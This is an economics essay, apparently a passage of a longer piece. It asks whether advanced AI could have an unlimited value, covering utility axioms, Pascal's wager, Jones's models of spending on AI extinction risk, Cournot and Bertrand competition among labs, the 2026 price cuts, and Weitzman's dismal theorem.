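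Restrepo proves the general version. In the long run, a worker doing a job that computers also do earns A × CEU, where A is what one more unit of computing adds to output and CEU is the amount of computing needed to replicate the worker's skill. Workers whose jobs nobody automates earn less than this, because otherwise automating those jobs would be profitable. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and almost all income goes to the owners of computers.

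In the model, total wages are at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, work as they used to and produce more than they earn outside. The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them and may end up worse off. Restrepo thinks AGI would limit this problem by increasing the supply of land and energy. But if some essential input couldn't be expanded or replaced, its price would have no ceiling, and its owners would collect more and more as the economy grew.

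The model partly addresses Byrnes's argument. The price of a unit of computing settles at A even though the amount of computing grows forever, because each new unit adds as much output as the last. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given and doesn't consider the cost of building more. If a unit costs much less than it will earn, its owners have a strong incentive to build more, and the explosive growth that Byrnes expects could follow. Restrepo finds no explosion in his model, even when AI does the scientific research, but that is because he assumes computing grows at a steady rate.

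Prices may not change smoothly before that point. If computing power is the limiting factor, wages change gradually as automation becomes affordable. If a suitable algorithm is missing, people with a skill that computers can't yet replicate may earn a large premium, which vanishes on the day someone automates the last of their tasks. A student who chose a career based on those wages could be badly misled.

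Restrepo's model shows that prices can stay finite and meaningful even with enormous growth and the automation of all essential work. But the model assumes competitive markets, so it can't be used to test whether they would survive AGI.

### Secure property and scarce goods

All the arguments for the lasting importance of money rely on secure property. L Rudolf L's permanent advantage for the rich, Trammell and Patel's compounding fortunes and the income of Restrepo's computer owners would all vanish if someone could take the data centres without paying. The arguments also require something to remain scarce. This condition is easily met in the near term, because computing, energy and land are limited and their owners sell them. It is always met in Restrepo's economy, because the supply of computing is limited at any given time.

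Money could stop measuring value even if some things stayed scarce, as long as those things were not for sale. This could happen if lab owners cared only about safety or political influence. Prices would still measure what a data centre was worth, but not what access to the owners' best model was worth. The owners would have to be close to the ceiling in the satiation example, though, and labs still have a great deal to spend money on because computing is so scarce in 2026.

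## The view that nothing is infinitely valuable

People who doubt that AI could be priceless point out that nobody treats anything as infinitely valuable. Commuters drive to work although driving might kill them, and health services decline to fund some treatments that would save lives. Even a lab that thinks it is building the most important technology in history has to decide how many computers to buy. If everything has a finite value, it seems AI should have a price too.

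"Nothing is infinitely valuable" can be a claim about preferences, budgets or conduct, and each claim needs its own evidence. The first is that no outcome is so good that people would accept any sacrifice for the slightest chance of it. The second is that nobody can pay an infinite price, however much they want to. The third is that people who describe AI's value as unlimited don't spend as if they believed it.

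### The continuity axiom

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed measuring how much a person wants something by the risks they would run to get it. Their theory relies on the continuity axiom, also called the Archimedean axiom. Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A. The axiom requires that some gamble between C and A is exactly as good to them as having B for certain:

If A ≺ B ≺ C, then B ~ {pC, (1 − p)A} for some probability p between 0 and 1.

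Here ≺ means "is worse than", ~ means "is as good as", and the gamble gives C with probability p and A otherwise.

Let A be getting nothing, with a utility of 0; B be getting $1, with a utility of 1; and C be a future in which AI has cured every disease. If C has a utility of a trillion, a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of C and otherwise A is worth exactly as much as the dollar. If C has infinite utility, the gamble is worth infinitely more than the dollar at any probability of C above zero, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. At a probability of zero, it is worth less than the dollar. No probability makes the two equal, so infinite value violates the axiom.

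Von Neumann and Morgenstern combined continuity with three other axioms: people can compare any two options, their rankings don't go in circles, and mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one they prefer. The two proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility that is always finite. This result depends on assuming continuity, so it can't show that a person who rejects that axiom is mistaken.

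### Lexicographic preferences

The simplest preferences that violate continuity are lexicographic. They rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose the owner of a lab ranks safety above money in this way and measures safety on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. She always chooses the safer option, however much money the other would bring, and considers money only when two options are equally safe.

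Gerard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no real-valued utility function can represent these preferences. At each level of safety, the owner prefers having $1 to having nothing, so the function must assign a higher number to having the dollar, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because everything at a higher level ranks above everything at a lower one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7, so each level would need its own fraction, but there are more levels between 0 and 1 than fractions.

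The owner can still rank any two options consistently. But she has no exchange rate between safety and money, so no amount of money can persuade her to accept even slightly less safety.

An owner can also refuse every price while satisfying the continuity axiom. The lab owner with $100 million in the previous section refused every price because control of her model added 0.02 to her utility and no amount of money could add 0.01. But another $100 million would add 0.005, so she would accept it for a deal with a 20% risk of losing control, which lowers her expected utility by only 0.004. A customer can't buy her model outright, but might be able to buy restricted access that carries some risk of theft. Continuity guarantees that money can compensate her for a small enough risk of losing what she cares about, but it doesn't guarantee that money can compensate her for losing it with certainty.

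### Pascal's wager and tiny probabilities

The best-known argument for infinite value is Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that salvation is infinitely good, so any chance of it justifies any finite sacrifice. The philosopher Alan Hájek accepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that this conflicts with the continuity axiom, but he has argued that rational people don't have to satisfy it.

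Some people hold similar views for non-religious reasons. They think that no number of ice creams could make up for a child's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a gamble that either kills someone or gives them $10. Many people say they would refuse it at any odds, which violates continuity. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. This is good evidence of how people behave, but it is less persuasive against someone who thinks people cross only because they forget about the risk.

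The standard objection to infinite values is that even a tiny change in the probability of an infinitely valuable outcome would outweigh everything of finite value. Someone who put infinite value on a good future with AI would give up all their wealth to make it one trillionth more likely, and would never buy a coffee if the money might do slightly more for AI safety.

Treating an outcome as infinitely valuable also gives poor guidance on how to achieve it. Suppose a good future has infinite value, and a safety programme would raise its chance from 10% to 90%. The expected value is infinite with or without the programme, so expected value gives no reason to run it. Critics of Pascal's wager found the same problem. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God has the same infinite expected value as believing outright, because half of an infinite reward is still infinite.

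One repair is to choose the action most likely to bring about the infinite good. Paul Bartha supports this approach in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* with relative utilities, which are ratios between the values of outcomes and can be infinite. A 90% chance is then better than a 10% chance, but money matters only for breaking ties, as it does for the lexicographic owner. Ties would be rare, because almost any action might slightly change the chance of a good future. Selling a model might raise that chance by paying for safety research, or lower it by helping a careless rival. The owner would have to ignore billions of dollars and decide by guessing which tiny effect was larger.

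These objections don't prove the continuity axiom, but they make it hard to believe that anyone lives by infinite values, so it is reasonable to assume that labs and their customers don't. This assumption rules out only the most extreme reason for refusing to sell.

### Budgets limit bids but not asking prices

Even a buyer who saw infinite value in AI could make only a finite bid, because their budget is finite. But a budget doesn't limit the price an owner can ask, as in the example of the man who needed an operation.

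Under the logarithmic utility from the previous section, the most a buyer would pay for a good can be far below the least an owner would accept for it. Suppose owning the good adds v to the utility of a person with wealth W. A buyer would pay at most x, where ln(W − x) + v = ln W, so x = W(1 − e⁻ᵛ). An owner with the same wealth would want at least W(eᵛ − 1) to sell it. If each has $100 million, the amounts are as follows.

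| Value of the good (v) | Most the buyer would pay | Least the owner would take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 1 | $63 million | $172 million |
| 5 | $99.3 million | $14.7 billion |
| 10 | just under $100 million | $2.2 trillion |

For a minor good, the bid and the asking price are almost the same. As the good becomes more important, the bid approaches the buyer's entire wealth and the asking price rises without limit. All the values in the table are finite, yet these two people would not trade in any of the four cases.

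Who ends up with a very valuable good may therefore depend on who had it first. If v is 5 for both people, the owner wants $14.7 billion, but the other person can offer less than $100 million. If the other person had owned the good first, they would have kept it for the same reason. So the failure to trade isn't evidence that the owner benefits more from the good.

The gap mostly disappears for a company that cares only about profit. A lab that could earn $500 million from its own projects should accept $501 million to give them up. Its asking price can be unlimited only if the people who control it want something besides money, such as safety or influence. OpenAI's old operating agreement allowed for this by putting its mission ahead of profit.

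### The value of a statistical life

Economists put a finite value on preventing deaths based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from a pollutant, and each would pay $100 to remove it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, and they calculate it by dividing what a person would pay by the reduction in their risk of death.

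The $10 million figure is not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death, or accept in exchange for dying. Most people don't have $10 million, and many wouldn't agree to die for any sum. The method works because $100 is a small part of each person's budget, so willingness to pay and willingness to accept are close.

The value of a statistical life gets harder to apply when the risks are larger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the figure of $10 million or more that US agencies routinely use. At $10 million, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. Average US output is only about $85,000 a person per year, so the country couldn't pay this out of one year's income.

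Jones points out that the $100,000 reflects the value of perhaps 40 more years of life, while output is an annual figure. Spread over 20 years, it would come to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. But the simple multiplication can't be extended to ever larger risks, since it gives $1 million for a ten-point risk and $10 million for certain death.

With a limited budget, the amount a person would pay rises less than proportionally with the size of the risk removed. Suppose someone will consume $56,000 a year for 40 years, or $2.24 million in total, can borrow against all of it, and has logarithmic utility that matches the $10 million figure for small risks. They would pay about $98,000 to remove a one-point risk of death, close to the $100,000 that multiplying by $10 million gives. They would pay about $807,000 to remove a ten-point risk and about $2.2 million, nearly their whole budget,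 to avoid certain death. For a one-point risk, the problem is therefore mostly how to spread the payments over time. For much larger risks, multiplying by $10 million gives sums that people couldn't pay in a lifetime.

### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones builds a model in which people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. His baseline is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. He assumes people care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

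The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. A rough linear calculation gives a spending level of 40%. The full model gives a lower level because each additional dollar removes less risk, while each further cut in consumption hurts more.

The best share depends heavily on the assumptions. It would fall to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and rise to 29.5% if people also cared about a future generation as large as the present one. Under some assumptions, it is best to spend nothing. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the value of the lives that spending could save (about 0.6 of a year's output in the baseline), the years of spending (ten), and the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate (half). The baseline product is 3. If the product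 is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. A total risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would lower it to 0.3.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he considered plausible, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, and it was zero in about a third of the simulations. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes, so the average is less informative than the spread. But Jones shows that people can put an extremely high value on survival and still have a finite budget for it.

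### What infinite riches are worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked the opposite question: how much risk of extinction would people accept in return for much faster growth? The answer depends mainly on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. He measures this with a number γ in the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, even with infinite consumption.

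If γ = 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, then u(c) = ū − 1/c. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so ū = 7. People's utility today is then 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If their consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, they would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get infinite consumption. In Jones's model, consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, so there is less to gain, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 7.1%. With γ = 3, it is 2.6%.

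With logarithmic utility, by contrast, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to get it, just as Pascal would accept any finite loss for a chance of salvation. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics concentrates on values of γ above 1. But economists have observed people's choices only at ordinary levels of wealth, and those choices are weak evidence of how people would value a million times as much consumption.

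Living longer can justify much larger risks than getting richer. When AI raises growth to 10% a year and γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't rapidly lose value the way extra consumption does. An AI that extended life could therefore be worth far more than one that only made people rich, although its value would still be finite.

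Total utility can still be infinite, however, even when each year's utility has a ceiling. If people give the distant future as much weight as the present, a good year repeated forever adds up without limit. Jones finds that, unless AI reduces mortality, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because survival becomes infinitely valuable. Jones's finite answers also depend on death being a finite loss. In Martin Weitzman's theorem on catastrophes, losses have no such limit, so willingness to pay to avoid them is unlimited.

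### How labs spend

If labs put an infinite value on developing the best AI first, they should spend everything they can raise on it. Economists often model such races as all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. A lab's bid is what it spends on computers and research, which it doesn't get back if it loses.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $1 trillion and can raise as much money as they like. Neither can settle on a fixed amount to spend, because if one always spent $600 billion, the other would spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each lab chooses its spending at random, with every amount from zero to $1 trillion equally likely. A lab that spends $600 billion has a 60% chance of winning, so its expected prize is $600 billion and it breaks even on average. Together the labs spend an average of $1 trillion, the full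 value of the prize.

If two labs compete for a $1 trillion prize and each can raise only $300 billion, both will spend all of it, because an even chance of winning is worth $500 billion. They would do the same for an infinite prize. Enormous spending therefore doesn't prove that labs consider AI infinitely valuable, since it also makes sense when the prize is merely large compared with their funds. A real lab that comes second loses less than this model implies, because it can still use its computers to serve customers.

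Anthropic's Dario Amodei doesn't want to spend everything he could raise. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he guessed that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. When Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing, Amodei said he was less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but fivefold annual growth would bring it to only $250 billion. Labs have to order computing a year or two in advance, and Amodei said that if he committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

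Amodei argued against ordering $10 trillion of computing from mid-2027 because the world couldn't produce that much, and because if the geniuses didn't arrive until mid-2028, Anthropic would go bankrupt before they could pay for it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasted his position with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American data centres, though Amodei said its computing purchases were comparable to those of the biggest players.

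Patel wasn't convinced. He said that if existing companies were slow to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. He pointed out that people earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, so even $5 trillion of computing would be a good purchase. Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of computing a year than from $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion, which is how bidders in an all-pay auction have to think. Amodei agreed that the lab would gain something, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

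Amodei's caution shows that budgets matter even to someone who expects AI to be worth trillions soon. It is weaker evidence that he puts a finite value on winning. A bankrupt lab can't win the race, so even an owner who cared only about winning would avoid ordering too many computers too early. It would be stronger evidence if a lab paid large dividends when it could safely have spent the money on research that improved its chances, since its owners would be trading some chance of winning for money.

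## The view that competition will keep advanced AI cheap

Even if AI were worth trillions of dollars to its users, competition between labs could keep its price close to the cost of supplying it. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect AI's value to be "unfathomably large" but doubt that labs can make lasting profits by selling access to models.

Suppose two labs have equally good models. A certain job costs either lab $10 to run and is worth $1,000 to the customer. If both charge $500, one can win all of the other's customers by charging $499. The other then charges $498, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $10, below which they would lose money. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The final price would still be $10 if the job were worth $1 million to the customer.

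A lab with a better model can charge more, but only for what its model adds over the best alternative, like the first lab in the drug company example. As Patel told Dario Amodei in their interview, "your margin is limited by how good the alternative is".

But the gap between the best model and its closest rival can itself become very valuable. Suppose a job is worth 10% less when done with the rival's model, which costs $10. The leader can charge up to $110 if the job is worth $1,000 with the best model, and about $100,000 if it is worth $1 million. So competition keeps AI cheap only if rivals stay close enough that the gap is worth little.

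Narayanan and Kapur think that selling access to models fits Bertrand's assumptions unusually well. At least three labs have similar models at similar costs, and hundreds of benchmarks let customers see how similar they are. The labs can all sell to the whole market, and routing software makes it easy to switch between them.

### Three sellers or six

Bertrand's argument assumes that each lab could serve all the customers it wins. But labs have to order computers long in advance, so a lab that undercut its rivals might not have enough computers to serve its new customers. The nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a market closer to this one, in which each firm decides how much to supply and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total supplied.

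Let *a* be the price at which nobody buys and *c* the cost of supplying a unit, and suppose that each $1 off the price sells another million units. If *n* firms each supply *q* million units, the price is p = a − nq. A firm that supplies one more unit earns p − c on it, but also lowers the price slightly on everything else it sells. It stops expanding when these effects balance, which happens at q = p − c. Putting the two equations together gives

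p = (a + nc)/(n + 1).

With *a* at $100 and *c* at $10, the results are as follows.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller, before training costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55.00 | $2,025 million |
| 3 | $32.50 | $506 million |
| 4 | $28.00 | $324 million |
| 6 | about $22.90 | $165 million |

Amodei mentioned Cournot when he told Patel how he expects the industry to develop. He predicts three or perhaps four leading firms, as in cloud computing, with margins that are neither astronomical nor zero. He thinks few others will enter because doing so takes enormous amounts of capital and skill, and a new entrant would lower the profits that attracted it.

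A bleaker forecast for the labs is that AGI will bring their profits close to zero. On this view, AI that improves itself will lead labs with similar chips and data to equally good software, leaving them to compete only on price. But the firms in Cournot's model also sell identical products and still make a profit. Identical AI systems would eliminate profits only if labs also had enough spare computing capacity to take each other's customers.

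The formula also shows that a higher value can raise the price. If *a* rises to $1,000, three sellers charge $257.50. The higher profits would attract new firms, and the number that could survive depends on the cost of training. Suppose each firm has to spend $400 million on training. When *a* is $100, at most three firms can cover this cost. When *a* is $1,000, up to 48 can, and with 48 firms the price is about $30, slightly lower than when *a* was $100. But if training costs also rise a hundredfold, only three firms can survive and the price is $257.50 again.

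Whether AI stays cheap as it gets more valuable depends partly on whether the cost of keeping up with the leading labs rises too. Amodei expects labs to push up each other's research budgets, which would limit the number of competitors.

Patel objected that there were already three leading labs and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that each model can be profitable while the company loses money. In his made-up example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the lab is by then spending $10 billion to train the next one. He expects profits once training budgets level off.

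### How customers respond to price

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of any given level of AI ability falls five- to tenfold a year. They attribute the fall to better hardware and algorithms as well as to economic forces such as competition, so it isn't proof that margins are shrinking.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied competition more directly, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet their share of tokens used on OpenRouter was about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% by August, and was back at 25% in December. Either the benchmarks don't measure something that customers care about, or customers distrust open models because of weaker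 brands, privacy concerns or a lack of support.

Open-weight models should be the purest case of price competition, because any company with enough chips can host the same model, and some models have more than 20 hosts. Demirer and colleagues compared the hosts' daily prices with the number of tokens they sold. When a host's price was 1% lower, it sold about 1.1% more tokens. If customers cared only about price, they would all have used the cheapest host. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, but the researchers still found their price differences surprisingly large.

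This estimate doesn't measure how much more AI people would use if all of it got cheaper. Some of the extra tokens came from other hosts, so total demand must respond by less than 1.1% in the short run. It could respond much more over several years, as firms find new uses. The estimate also partly reflects OpenRouter's own software, which chooses the host for many users. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

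Closed models competed even less on price. Weighted by usage, their prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. New releases often took customers from the same lab's older models instead of from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, for example, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. This supports Amodei's claim that models are less interchangeable than cloud services.

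### The price cuts of 2026

Price competition was much fiercer in the summer of 2026. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported that within eight days in July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released models that threatened the leading labs' prices. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it on coding benchmarks. Big Technology suggested that there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three. In the Cournot example, going from three sellers to six cuts the price by 30% and each seller's profit by two-thirds.

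OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic announced price cuts in August. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that American businesses using the spending platform Ramp were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens by September, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Since the start of August, the average had fallen 38% to 48 cents for OpenAI and 22% to 90 cents for Anthropic.

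These averages also fall when customers switch to cheaper models, and many did. The share of usage going to frontier models dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month. Ramp's chief economist said companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Only 3.6% of the businesses used open or Chinese models, so open-weight models can't have caused much of this directly. The pressure seems to have come mostly from the American labs' own mid-tier models. Anthropic still charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI. The economist took this as a sign that Anthropic probably had some pricing power, though he thought it was weakening.

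### How long a lead lasts

A lab can charge a premium until someone else offers the same ability for less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long this takes by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open model. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

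Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. Raschka's three-month estimate may therefore be too short for work that doesn't resemble a public test. Labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

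The lag matters because labs have to recover their training costs. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), says they earn back much of the cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. Amodei's hypothetical model earns $3 billion a year after running costs, or $250 million a month. If an open copy eliminated its margin after three months, it would have earned $750 million, less than the $1 billion it cost to train. After six months, it would have earned $1.5 billion. Real margins don't disappear all at once, but a few months' difference could decide whether a model recovers its training cost.

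Open models aren't always sold at a deep discount, however. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi also cost a fifth of what Anthropic had charged for Fable 5.1, which scored slightly lower on one independent index. Now that the weights are public, other companies can host the model and undercut Moonshot.

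### What earlier innovators kept

Inventors have usually kept very little of the value they created. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that he estimated their share started at 7% and shrank over time. At the 2.2% rate, an invention worth $100 billion to society would bring its inventors $2.2 billion, and nearly all the rest would go to customers through lower prices and better products.

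This is an average over very different industries, so it is a weak guide to any one of them. Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that needed huge investments in infrastructure. Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines mostly ended up with thin margins. In the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. Cloud computing did better by making it hard for customers to leave, and chip manufacturing did better because the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

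Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead thinks railway, electricity and telecom companies failed to capture more of the value mainly because governments regulated them. If he is right, their thin margins are weaker evidence of what would happen in an unregulated AI market.

### Scarce computing and customers who want the best

Prices can stay far above cost while computing is scarce. In the Cournot example, customers would buy 90 million units at $10, the cost of supplying each unit. If computers could supply only 60 million, the price would be $40 no matter how many labs were competing. But the labs might not keep the difference, because they also compete for chips, and chip makers could charge them more.

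Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary because companies are building more data centres and algorithms are becoming more efficient. Shortages of railway and fibre-optic capacity also proved temporary. This outcome is less certain for AI that can do any job because, as Byrnes argues, each increase in supply would make new uses worthwhile.

Another reply is that some customers will always pay for the best model. In June 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that coding agents had created the first large market of this kind. People who depend on these agents at work get more done with a better one, and Lambert said he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools he was already using. He compared the choice to buying an iPhone over a cheaper but more annoying Android phone.

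Lambert predicts that a few closed labs will sell premium products, while many companies offer open models at commodity prices for routine and specialised work. He expects the open market to be worth more in total, with the revenue spread over many more firms. The closed labs would release their best models later through APIs, partly to prevent copying.

The evidence fits the idea of two markets better than the idea that most serious users will insist on the best model. In late 2025, at least 90% of the tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data went to models clearly below the frontier. In August, after Lambert wrote, even the top 1% of spenders among Ramp's firms cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%, to about $7,200 a month. A customer may pay a large premium for the hardest tasks and still send most of its work to a cheaper model.

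### Products that are hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur think labs can escape low margins by selling products built on their models. A company can easily switch models, but it would have a much harder time replacing an AI system that stores its documents, keeps records of its past projects and runs its procedures. Employees also get used to a particular tool and may forget how to work without it. The most extreme case would be a "digital worker" embedded in every team, which could hold so much information about the company that the company couldn't replace it.

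If switching to a rival AI supplier would cost a company $20 million in lost records, new software and retraining, its current supplier can charge up to $20 million more than the rival for an equally good product. AI could therefore be expensive for this company even if models cost almost nothing.

But labs also compete to sign up new customers. If each lab expects to overcharge a new customer by $20 million later, it can afford to discount its price by nearly that much now. Competition may then make AI cheap at first and expensive later. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, although gross margins exclude the cost of winning customers.

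Labs may not be able to build this kind of lock-in. Much of the data they would need is in systems owned by companies such as Salesforce and SAP, and Microsoft and Google can bundle AI with software that businesses already buy. Large customers can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms on Azure relied on one model for nearly all their usage, but the reason could as easily be habit as lock-in.

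### If AI could build its own rivals

The strongest reason to expect cheap AI is that AI might make competing models easy to build. Patel pointed out that AI research depends especially on raw intellectual power, which AGI would make abundant, and that new algorithms already spread unusually fast. In the Cournot example, if the cost of entry fell from $400 million to $4 million, the market would support 44 firms instead of three, and the price would fall from $32.50 to $12.

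Amodei accepts that this could happen, but he says it would affect every industry. If anyone could use AI to build anything, no company would have much protection from competitors. This would also undermine the lock-in that Narayanan and Kapur expect, because an AI that can build a rival model can presumably also copy a software product and move a customer's records into the copy.

Even then, AI wouldn't be free, because new firms would still need chips and electricity to train and run their models. Profits might move from the labs to the owners of the chips and the suppliers of electricity. If everyone wanted more computing at once, the price of AI could stay well above today's cost of running a model.

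Self-improving AI could also have the opposite effect. If only the leading lab had it and used it to improve faster than its rivals, the gap between its model and the next best would keep growing. The lab could then charge for most of the model's value, or keep the model for itself. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a runaway lead highly implausible, and Lambert thinks people exaggerate the advantage that self-improvement would give closed labs. For competition to keep AI cheap once AI can improve itself, rivals would need access to an AI good enough to do the research, and enough computers to run it.

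## Can willingness to pay be infinite? The argument over catastrophic risk

Competition can keep a price far below what buyers would pay, but it doesn't limit how much they would pay. Economists have argued over whether that amount could be infinite for protection against catastrophic climate change. The argument began when Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Under its assumptions, there is no limit to the rate at which people should be willing to give up consumption today for consumption in an uncertain future. Most of his critics accept the proof but dispute what it implies about how much anyone would actually pay.

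### How the rate becomes infinite

Weitzman compares the present with a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, after any damage from climate change, is an uncertain amount C. He assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that people feel the same about a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. The utility function is the one Jones used, without the constant ū:

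u(C) = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η),

where η plays the role of Jones's γ and measures risk aversion. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η). Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for η. Utility is then −1/C, and halving people's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.

People would give up β × E[C^(−η)] units today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future, where β is a discount factor and E denotes expected value. This rate is marginal, so it is exact only for tiny amounts.

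Suppose the logarithm of C is normally distributed with mean zero and known standard deviation s. With η = 2 and no discounting, the rate is e^(2s²), which is finite for every s but grows extremely fast. It is about 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 79 trillion when s is 4.

The problem arises when s is unknown. In the climate case, s loosely represents how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman starts from a prior belief that gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), where k reflects the strength of prior knowledge. This makes large values unlikely without ruling any out. After n observations, the weight on large values of s is roughly proportional to s^(−(n + k)).

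If n + k is 10, doubling a large s cuts its probability by a factor of about 1,000. Going from s = 2 to s = 4 raises the rate 26 billion-fold, which far outweighs the lower probability. The next doubling raises the rate by vastly more, so the average rate over all values of s is infinite. With more observations, s has to be larger before the rate grows faster than the probability falls, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

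Averaging over the unknown s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. As the logarithm of consumption becomes more negative, its probability falls only as a power, while marginal utility rises exponentially. The result doesn't require η to be 2, only that relative risk aversion stays above zero when consumption gets very low.

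Weitzman makes the rate finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. He derives this minimum from λ, a number similar to the value of a statistical life. People would pay a fraction pλ of their consumption to remove a small risk p of catastrophe. Strictly stated, the dismal theorem is that the rate rises without limit as λ does.

In his numerical example, λ is about 1,000, η is 2, and the probability p of a catastrophe that ends all life is 0.5%. People would then pay a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of their consumption, or 83%, to remove the risk. They would pay 33% if λ were 100, which is roughly the figure for an individual life, and 98% if it were 10,000. These amounts are all finite, but which one is right depends on λ, which nobody has measured for such a catastrophe.

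### A case in numbers

Take someone with the utility function u(c) = −1/c who consumes 100 today. There is a 0.1% chance of a future in which they will have only 0.01. A seller offers to deliver additional consumption in that future, and the buyer doesn't discount the future. Marginal utility is 1/c², so the rate at which the buyer would give up consumption today is

(0.001 × 1/0.01²) ÷ (1/100²) = 10 ÷ 0.0001 = 100,000.

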